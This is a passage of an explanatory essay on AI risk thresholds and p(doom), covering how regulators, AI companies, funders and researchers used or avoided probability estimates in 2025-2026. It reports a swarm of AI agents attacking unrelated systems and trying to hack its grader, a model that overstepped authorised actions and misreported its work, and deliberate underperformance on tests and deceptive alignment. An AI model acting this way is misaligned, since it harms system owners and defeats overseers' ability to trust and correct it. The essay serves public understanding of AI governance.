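A regulator can also use a risk threshold indirectly, to set a capability threshold. Suppose the regulator won't accept a yearly outbreak risk above 0.5%. The forecasters in the laboratory study estimated this risk at 0.3% if 5% of novices succeed with AI and 0.7% if 25% do. If the risk rises linearly between those points, it reaches 0.5% when 15% succeed. The regulator could then require extra safeguards for any model that enables at least 15% of novices to complete the tasks. Each new model would need a trial, but nobody would have to estimate the outbreak risk again.

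Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in starting from the risk. It makes different dangers comparable. Without a common unit, a company might demand safeguards once cyberattacks were expected to kill ten people a year, but ignore biological risks until the figure reached a thousand. A limit on risk also obliges people to act on their estimates, and a company that sets one in advance can't decide later that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Regulators could also leave the choice of safeguards to companies, although they would need a lot of expertise to check the companies' estimates.

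The main argument against risk thresholds is that the estimates are unreliable, which critics also say about p(doom). General-purpose models also have so many uses that a regulator would have to specify which harms count. People would have to agree on how to value lives, future generations and the benefits of AI. Companies might produce low estimates to stay under the threshold.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. Exceeding a risk threshold might oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests, without automatically stopping a release. They say risk estimates should carry more weight if they become more reliable. They also think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limits.

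With the indirect method, experts can argue about probabilities when they set the threshold instead of before every release, when a company is impatient to launch. But thresholds go out of date. If DNA companies started screening every order, a model above the threshold would become less dangerous but would still be above it.

### How nuclear regulators use numerical goals

Nuclear regulators have worked with numerical limits for decades. In Britain, a nuclear plant is unacceptable if it gives a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, while a chance below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between those levels, operators have to keep reducing the risk until the cost of further reductions would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

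That standard is stricter than the minister's switching point. If a regulator considers a cost grossly disproportionate only when it exceeds three times the expected loss prevented, the safeguard that was worth adopting above 2% becomes compulsory above about 0.7%.

Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1983 safety goals, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident for people within a mile of a plant should be no more than 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. The same fraction applies to cancer deaths among people within 50 miles. The commission uses the goals to judge whether plants in general need new safety requirements, which is the indirect use that Koessler and colleagues recommend for AI.

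When an operator wants to modify a plant, the commission considers how much the change would raise the calculated risk of damage to the reactor core. Even if the increase is small, the commission approves the change only if the plant keeps several layers of protection and adequate safety margins, and the operator monitors the effects. The commission calls this approach "risk-informed" rather than "risk-based".

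AI developers would find such calculations much harder. Nuclear engineers have records of how often pumps and valves fail, and most of the harm from an accident falls on the area around the plant. People all over the world can use the same AI model, including for purposes its developer never considered.

Many regulators set separate limits for the risk to an individual and the risk of a disaster that kills many people at once. The epidemic forecasts show why both are necessary. The experts' estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic was 1.2 percentage points higher if AI matched the virologists. If the epidemic killed 100,000 of the world's roughly 8 billion people, the extra risk to an average person would be about 0.15 in a million per year. That is well below one in a million, a common limit for individuals, so an individual limit alone would allow the increase.

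For a disaster with 1,000 deaths, however, other industries' limits on the yearly probability range from one in a million to one in 100 billion. The forecast's extra 1.2% is 12,000 times the highest of these limits, for a disaster a hundred times as large. The comparison is imperfect because each limit applies to one installation or activity, while the forecast covers every AI model. Still, a developer who quoted only the individual risk could make almost any global danger look negligible.

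### What companies and the European Union require

AI companies mostly use capability thresholds. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" (significant help with building a weapon) identify a real concern but are too imprecise to enforce consistently.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model reaches the "High" threshold if its capabilities significantly increase the risk of such harm through existing routes. It reaches "Critical" if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat. OpenAI won't release a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether they do, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

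The framework quantifies the severity of harm but not its likelihood, so *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored it only 10% for how well it expresses its risk tolerance in probabilities.

OpenAI makes more use of probabilities in its newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from loss of control, and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But it sets no maximum probability of harm for releasing a model. It decides whether a model has crossed a threshold through a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

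Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to estimate the probability and severity of the most serious risks, but they can express these estimates in words, such as "unlikely", instead of figures. They also have to define tiers of risk in terms of what models can do, and may include risk estimates in those definitions.

Google DeepMind's cyber threshold comes closest to a limit on risk. A model crosses it if it helps with major cyberattacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". But the threshold includes no figure for the probability or severity of that harm. Google DeepMind (2025) also describes making "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". In April 2026, the company added another set of capability levels to track.

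*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks. An earlier version of its policy left the threshold undecided because the right one was unclear, and the February 2026 version dropped the category. Anthropic still tests its models' cyber abilities, but its policy doesn't commit it to adding safeguards when those abilities reach a particular level.

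The same model could therefore face different rules at different companies. A model that can attack reasonably well-defended networks without human help crosses OpenAI's High threshold even if few people are likely to misuse it, but it crosses Google DeepMind's threshold only if it is also likely to add a lot of harm. Anterola and colleagues worry about such differences and expect companies with strict thresholds to face pressure to match those with weaker ones.

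### Astra and the Critical threshold

In August 2026 OpenAI based a major decision on a capability threshold. It concluded from tests and expert assessments that it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities" in its forthcoming Astra model. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then slowed the growth of its training runs and paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI attributed these steps to the evidence about Astra, rapid progress in its own research, and a separate security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face.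 It also expanded its monitoring of models, which adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run them.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, which no earlier OpenAI model had done. With the right tools and access, Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI's explanation of the slowdown contains no probability of catastrophe, and people at the company with very different estimates of p(doom) could have agreed to it. But "cannot rule out" is still a judgment about probability. One person might rule out a capability when its probability falls below 5%, and another only below 0.1%.

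The right cut-off for pausing depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If failing to pause for a dangerous model would do 100 times as much harm as pausing for a safe one, a pause is worthwhile when the chance that the model is dangerous is above about 1%. A company that acts because it "cannot rule out" that a model is dangerous has accepted some such cut-off, even if nobody has calculated it.

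OpenAI wants to go further and have structured safety documentation before it continues any major reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about the risk, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes safety cases as an aspiration, because unexpected complexity at each new level of capability makes it hard to be as rigorous about AI as about aircraft or reactors.

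### Calculating the damage from cyberattacks

Some researchers are trying to calculate the risk that capability thresholds leave out. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models, developed mainly at the organisation SaferAI, each covering a different attack. In one, criminals break into a small company's systems, steal its data, lock its files and demand a ransom.

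They build each model in six steps:

1. Choose a type of attacker, target and method.
2. Divide the yearly damage into four factors: the number of attackers, the attacks each one attempts per year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage it does if it succeeds.
3. Estimate every factor for a world without useful AI, from past attacks and expert advice.
4. Pick tests that indicate how capable an AI model is. Murray and colleagues used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software flaws.
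5. Ask experts how each factor would change if AI could solve test problems of a given difficulty.
6. Draw values at random from the experts' ranges many times and multiply the factors together, to find how much the total damage could vary.

Because the four factors multiply, modest changes can have a large combined effect. If AI raised each factor by a fifth, the expected damage would roughly double. The chance of success is also a product, since an attacker has to complete every step. If each of five steps has a 50% chance of success, the overall chance is about 3%. If each has a 60% chance, the overall chance is nearly 8%.

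In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated damage was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. It would be significantly higher still if AI could solve every problem in both tests. No single factor accounted for most of the increase, and AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

These results depend heavily on who supplied the estimates. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The ransomware scenario alone could require 50 estimates from each expert. For all nine scenarios, they also asked an AI model to play five different experts. In the ransomware scenario, the AI's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The increase in total risk could be more than ten times larger with the human estimates than with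 the AI's. The results for the other eight scenarios relied on the AI's estimates, so they may understate the risk.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. They publish the numbers partly to help experts pinpoint their disagreements. Astra's abilities also suggest that the results that assume much stronger AI are now more relevant than those for the models of October 2025.

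Anterola and colleagues apply the same kind of calculation to company thresholds. For each type of attack, they multiply the yearly number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm that would occur without AI. They also adjust the total for how a company releases the model. Access through a public interface counts as 1, access limited to trusted users counts as less, and letting anyone download the model can count as more because people can remove its safeguards.

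They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. If a regulator prohibited any release that would add more than $3 billion a year, a model that raised cybercrime by 1% would break the limit on the central estimate, because it would add $5 billion. At the bottom of the range, it would add only $1 billion and be allowed. The legality of the release would therefore depend on how much cybercrime already costs, an uncertainty unrelated to AI.

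Anterola and colleagues treat their own numbers as illustrative. For biological risks, they find the evidence too thin to support any numerical limit. The epidemic forecasts are judgments about the final risk rather than measurements of the factors behind it, so they don't supply the missing evidence. For AI that automates AI research, Anterola and colleagues would set the threshold at a clear acceleration in AI progress compared with the earlier trend, without estimating harm.

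### Favourable estimates and hidden ones

Anyone who wants to release a model has a reason to find that its risk is just below the limit, and they can do so without lying. In the survey about the laboratory trial, a quarter of respondents put the outbreak risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more. A company that had to show a risk below 0.1% could pass or fail depending on which sincere experts it consulted.

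Koessler and colleagues accept that risk thresholds create this incentive and that a number can make a convenient guess look scientific. But companies that avoid numbers still make the same judgments when they decide which models to release. For instance, a threshold based on whether a model helps novices make weapons reflects beliefs about how many novices would try and how many would succeed.

Someone could calculate the probability that such a decision implies. Suppose a safeguard costs $500 million a year and removes two thirds of the risk of an epidemic that would kill 100,000 people. At $10 million per life, the epidemic would be a loss of $1 trillion, so the safeguard is worth its cost if the yearly risk without it is above 0.075%. A company that weighs costs and benefits this way and requires the safeguard only above a certain capability threshold is acting as if the risk passes 0.075%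 at that threshold. Outsiders can't dispute that figure if the company never states it.

Hidden estimates can also make a threshold too strict. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies seemed to consider mainly whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely the harm was. A model might in theory be able to help a terrorist, but other obstacles might make an attack very unlikely.

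The reply shows that leaving out the numbers doesn't remove the judgments behind them, but the incentive for favourable estimates remains. Outsiders can repeat a capability test more easily than they can check a probability, which is a good reason to rely on tests for individual releases. Tests also leave some room for discretion, since OpenAI combines the results with its holistic judgment. It is also studying whether a model might deliberately perform worse when tested.

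Companies can also make a risk look smaller by choosing what to compare it with. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that many developers assess marginal risk, the increase over some baseline, but use different baselines. If the baseline includes rivals' models, total risk can keep growing without any company exceeding its limit. Suppose five companies are each allowed to add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk of a catastrophe. Together they can add half a point, and if next year's baseline includes one another's models, they can then add another half point.

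OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections, but only after judging that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also promises to announce the change and to remain more protective than the rival. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies count the risks they expect from competitors, each could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

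One of their remedies is to divide an estimate among several assessors. For a biological attack, separate people could estimate how much a model helps with the idea, the materials, the production, the preparation and the release, so that no assessor controls the overall estimate. But if all five worked for the company and each set their estimate a fifth too low, the product of their estimates would be about two thirds too low.

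Outside assessors would reduce that danger, and a regulator could make its own estimate, but neither a company nor a government has all the necessary information. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have intelligence about potential attackers and society's weaknesses.

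## What funders, companies and governments did with the numbers

In 2022 the Future Fund, which had ties to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of up to $1.5 million in the contest for which Bates wrote the essay on "dissolving" AI risk. The contest's rules set thresholds for how far an estimate would have to move before the fund considered the change important. These thresholds are close to the cut-offs that Putera asked for.

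### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

Nick Beckstead, who announced the contest, published his own estimates for three questions and the changes that would earn the largest prizes.

| Question | Estimate | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from losing control of AGI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
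| AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | No prize |

If the minister's advisers were answering the first question, their estimates of 5% and 40% would both fall outside the 7% to 35% range. An essay that moved Beckstead to either figure would have won at least $500,000. An essay that moved him from 15% to only 10% or 20% would have won neither of the large prizes. Beckstead explained that big changes would have "much clearer consequences for our work" and would be easier to recognise. He also thought that big changes have more potential value and that fewer people aim for them.

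The prizes were small compared with the budget. Beckstead expected better answers to change how the fund allocated hundreds of millions of dollars. If the fund gave away $300 million and better answers made those grants 1% more effective, the gain would be worth $3 million, twice the largest prize.

Beckstead said that estimates of 7% or 35% would significantly alter the fund's thinking, but he didn't name grants that it would cancel at 7% or add at 35%, so these weren't switching points in the full sense. The estimates were also his own, and he warned that his colleagues and the fund's donors might not share them. He strongly suspected that the fund was making at least one of three mistakes: taking AI too seriously, not focusing on it enough, or working on the wrong parts of the problem. The fund couldn't detect the third mistake from a change in the estimate of total risk.

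The fund would also have judged whether an essay had changed its mind, and it could have saved money by staying unconvinced. As a check, a panel of superforecasters was to review popular entries and could recommend prizes of $200,000 or more for any the fund had wrongly passed over.

The contest ended before it could show whether a changed estimate would lead the fund to change its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy, the fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes would very probably go unpaid.

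Open Philanthropy (2023) launched a smaller successor in March 2023, with $225,000 in prizes for six essays. The judges were employees whose own estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe, if AGI arrived by 2070, ranged from about 5% to about 50%. People whose estimates differed by a factor of ten therefore worked for the same grantmaker, though they may not have wanted the same grants. Some worked on global health, where someone who doubted the danger from AI could leave AI grants to colleagues.

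The rules also rewarded essays that changed the shape of a judge's probability distribution, which "could have strategic implications" even if the central estimate stayed the same. For example, of the minister's three options, the safeguard and the halt are equally good at 20%, each with an expected total of 11. If the minister is sure of the 20%, a further study is worth nothing. If the minister instead thinks 1% and 39% are equally likely to be right, the average is still 20%, but a study that settled the question would lower the expected total to about 7, making it worth about four times the price of the safeguard.

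Open Philanthropy received 135 entries to its AI Worldviews Contest. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists several winners who argued that AI was less dangerous or would arrive later. David Wheaton put the chance of deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its makers' goals, at less than 1% by default. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued that financial markets weren't pricing in advanced AI within 30 years. Bates's essay won $25,000.

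Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI far lower than experts did. Schukraft called the results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". In December 2022, before the results came out, Open Philanthropy recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's future research.

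Schukraft doesn't say whether any judge changed an estimate or whether any grant changed as a result. The prizes are weak evidence that anyone changed their mind, because the judges sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected. Still, the $6.3 million fits Shulman's view that better estimates are worth a lot of money to people who set budgets.

### Why leaders with high estimates kept building

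Growiec and Prettner pointed out that Musk, Altman and Amodei have all named substantial risks while their companies kept developing AI. Amodei's estimate was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

Amodei's reason for building AI despite the danger doesn't depend on the danger being small. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects the idea that AI development is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. He believes that people can make the risks very small by building carefully, and that AI is safer overall because Anthropic exists. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", Anthropic's responsible practices attract some job candidates, and competitors who lose those candidates become more interested in the practices.

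Leaving aside AI's benefits, the argument works whenever Anthropic's presence lowers the risk. A reduction of one percentage point would justify the company whether the risk started at 25% or 5%, and an increase of one point would count against it. Disputing the argument therefore requires showing that Anthropic raises the risk, and a high p(doom) doesn't show that.

Amodei admits that a leading company also speeds up the whole field. Suppose Anthropic's example makes other companies careful enough to remove 10% of the risk, but the faster race then raises the remaining risk by 15%. The result is 0.9 × 1.15 = 1.035, so the risk ends up 3.5% higher than before, whether it started at 5% or 25%. If the faster race adds only 5%, the result is 0.945, so Anthropic lowers the risk by 5.5%. These percentages are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones because nobody can observe a world without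 Anthropic.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic's influence on its competitors is bad on balance. In his view, it encourages them to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices, and even the best of those practices are "woefully inadequate". He also complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that careful work can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but their success is weak evidence about systems more capable than people.

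Researchers inside the companies have a similar reason for staying. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, said these researchers see the hazards clearly but expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. This reasoning also works at almost any estimate of the risk, and every company can apply it to its competitors.

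Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That implies he would consider some level of remaining risk too high, but he gives no figure for it.

### The warnings and the call for a slower pace in September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, writing that the people who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade is over. His post had more than 110 million views within about a day. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one. A third researcher, Samuel Marks, said that more senior employees were generally more concerned, according to Axios' *Anthropic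 insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

Hubinger's figure was a personal lower bound on the risk from systems that don't exist yet. PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that he considered the risk from current models "low", but a headline can easily leave that out. Axios pointed out that people inside an AI company may use a 10% estimate as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while most people compare it with the risk they would accept from a plane or a drug.

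Four days later Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, and the heads of three rival companies had endorsed it by the evening. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Amodei published it at 10 a.m. Washington time and that Musk endorsed it an hour later, Sam Altman at 12:30 p.m. and Demis Hassabis at 7 p.m. Other executives disagreed. The table draws on Huamani (2026), *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*.

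| Company head | Response | Reason, condition or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Progress should be slower than it could be, but shouldn't stop | Competitive pressure doesn't justify recklessness |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX | "Dario is right" | Competitors should test one another's models |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction is correct | The details need work; an industry-funded body could set standards |
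| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Welcomed "deliberate pacing" | A handful of companies must not control the process |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Opposed a coordinated slowdown | Each company is responsible for safety and already faces liability |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Opposed a slowdown | Market forces are enough, without new laws |

These positions differ on who can be trusted to control the pace. Zuckerberg could think that each company should set its own pace whether his p(doom) is low or high.

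Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says two things convinced him, neither of which is a probability of catastrophe. The first is that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second is the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them.

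The damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This forecast is about a specific kind of event in the near future, so people can check it much sooner than a p(doom). He doesn't say in that passage how likely the event is.

He thinks a slowdown makes sense now but made little sense in 2023, when prominent people first called for a pause, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous ones. He compares studying those early models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he considered the models a "gold mine" of information and believed that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

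In the minister's terms, this is a change in f, the fraction of the risk that a measure removes. Suppose p(doom) was 25% in both 2023 and 2026. If a one-year delay in 2023 would have removed 1% of the risk, it would have lowered p(doom) by 0.25 percentage points. If the same delay in 2026 would remove 30% of the risk, it would lower p(doom) by 7.5 points. The benefit of the delay is thirty times larger in 2026, even though p(doom) without it is the same. Bostrom's advice to pause near the end also assumes that a later delay removes more of the risk.

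Amodei also argues that companies in democracies can't slow down by more than their lead over China without creating a serious national security risk. If the lead were six months, advisers with a p(doom) of 5% and 40% who accepted this argument would both limit the slowdown to six months. But the limit assumes that a Chinese lead would be worse than the extra danger of going faster. If the risk of an accident were high enough, going faster would be worse, as in Shulman's racing example, so p(doom) could still affect whether the limit is right.

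### Whether Hubinger's number made the difference

Statements like these show the reasons people gave and the order of events, but they can't establish what caused a decision, because executives may leave out their real reasons or not know them.

OpenAI and Anthropic supported slowing down before Hubinger's figure appeared, so it can't be what first persuaded them. Scribner (2026) reports in *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* that both companies backed a call in July for governments to set up a coordinated way of slowing risky jumps in capability. Both had also paused some of their own development over safety concerns and resumed it after adding safeguards. The figure could still have influenced when Amodei published his essay, or how quickly his rivals agreed with it.

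The companies faced other pressures that week. Berkowitz notes that the US midterm elections were 51 days away, that data centres were unpopular, and that members of Congress were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI. By endorsing safety measures, the companies might avoid harsher ones designed without them. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their proposal was either a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain, or an election-season stunt.

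Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in front may have less to lose from a general slowdown than one trying to catch up, so Amodei's essay would make commercial sense at a low p(doom) as well as a high one, though this doesn't show that he was insincere.

Coxon's case is different because he gave up a financial stake. He told Axios that he had left the company two months before any of his shares vested, so he no longer gained from a higher valuation (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). That is a good reason to believe he meant what he said, though it doesn't make his estimate of the danger more accurate.

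On 30 November Anthropic partly met Sacks's challenge. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and will delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, a six-week delay lowers a 20% risk to about 19.8%. If it removes half each year, the risk falls to about 18.5%. Anthropic's share price rose by about 8% in early trading after the news, which suggests that investors didn't expect the new measures to cost the company much. The delay is therefore weaker evidence of alarm than one that clearly hurt the business.

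The figure had a more visible effect on public attention. Axios describes p(doom) turning within days from an obscure debate into a question for lawmakers, investors and millions of others. Senator Bernie Sanders responded to the researchers' warnings by inviting other senators to a briefing on the dangers, although he was already campaigning for a pause and a ban on the most advanced AI. A frightening number from inside a leading company may get people to discuss a problem they had ignored, even if they then choose among measures that had already been proposed.

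### Decisions about particular models

On 28 September, 20 days after Hubinger's post, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its new GPT-6.1 Astra model, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had been expected to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, explained that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One tested whether it did only what the user had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done during a task.

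People with very different estimates of p(doom) could agree to hold the model back, as with OpenAI's slowdown in August. OpenAI could still offer its customers the older model, so it lost only the improvements in the new one. When the alternative is that close in value, even a small increase in risk can justify waiting.

Comparing a new model with an older one is much less useful for deciding whether the older one was safe enough. An adviser who puts the risk at 40% might want to withdraw both, even if one scored better than the other. A company that only requires each model to be at least as safe as the last can also keep releasing models that are equally dangerous but more capable, and the same fault may do more harm in a more capable model.

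The US government had intervened more forcefully in June. According to Scribner, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take the models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline, and Mythos returned in a limited form after Anthropic added safeguards. The order came almost three months before Hubinger's estimate made headlines. Scribner's account includes no probability of catastrophe, and no new estimate of the overall danger accompanied Mythos's return.

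An order like this is a much smaller commitment than a halt to AI development. It affects one company's products, and the government can lift it within weeks. The minister might reasonably impose one because of a worrying test result, then decide what to do next after learning more. A treaty or a long halt would be far harder to reverse, so the government would have more reason to estimate the total risk first.

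The other American measures that Scribner describes are mild. Under a voluntary White House scheme, federal officials can see new models up to 30 days early, but there is no mandatory national framework. Amodei welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Both measures resemble the "no regret" policies that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, so an adviser who puts the risk at 5% and one who puts it at 40% could easily support them. Much more restrictive proposals, including Sanders's ban, were still only proposals in September, and politicians worried that strict rules would help China.

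### People deciding for themselves

Coxon and Hubinger agreed about the danger but made opposite choices. Coxon left the AI industry, while Hubinger was still leading a safety team at Anthropic when he posted his estimate, and said he believed the company was trying its best. If Hubinger thought his work there lowered the risk, a higher estimate could be a reason to stay. Coxon considered the companies' safety work genuine but not enough to counter commercial pressure, which would make the same estimate a reason to leave.

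In the summer of 2026, immediately after receiving a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, Jacob Tsimerman announced that he would give up mathematical research to work on AI safety. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, reports that Tsimerman did so because he was very worried that AI could kill everyone and because he saw little future for the kind of mathematics he liked doing. With a lower estimate of the risk, he might have stayed in mathematics, or he might have left anyway as AI took over more of the work.

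In September Tsimerman set up the Mathematical AI Safety Institute and asked Timothy Gowers, another prominent mathematician, to join its scientific advisory panel. Gowers was less worried than Tsimerman, but he agreed because he didn't know how worried he ought to be, and because the stakes were so high that he wanted as many people as possible to think seriously about the question.

Gowers gives a short calculation in support of the institute. If mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is more than eight million. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, the sum is

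0.001 × 8.2 billion = 8.2 million

This calculation treats the 0.1% as a tenth of a percentage point, such as a fall in risk from 5% to 4.9% or from 40% to 39.9%. The work would save 8.2 million lives in expectation in both cases, so the starting level of risk makes no difference. If 0.1% instead meant a thousandth of the existing risk, the work would save 410,000 lives in expectation at 5% and about 3.3 million at 40%. Even saving 410,000 lives would be an extraordinary achievement for a small institute.

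Whether mathematicians can reduce the risk by that much is uncertain, and Gowers only assumes it. If the institute had one chance in a thousand of doing so, and otherwise achieved nothing, the expected number would fall from 8.2 million to 8,200. The work might still be an excellent use of a few mathematicians' time, but the argument now depends on the one-in-a-thousand figure, which is as much a guess as any p(doom). Tsimerman thinks an international treaty to slow down AI would probably do far more for safety, especially in the short term, but he supports the mathematical work because he wants "all hands on deck".

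Gowers does think the level of risk would matter for larger personal sacrifices. He had avoided studying the subject partly because he feared what he might then have to do. If he came to believe AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years, he wonders whether he could look his one-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to prevent it. Joining an advisory panel is a much smaller commitment, and he could accept a seat without having an estimate.

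He compares this reluctance with his decision years ago not to read *Animal Liberation*, a book by the philosopher Peter Singer, after someone told him that nobody could read it without becoming a vegetarian. He kept eating meat, later cut down because of climate change, and only then began to care more about the animals. People who start working on AI safety for some other reason, such as curiosity or a job offer, might likewise come to think the danger is greater.
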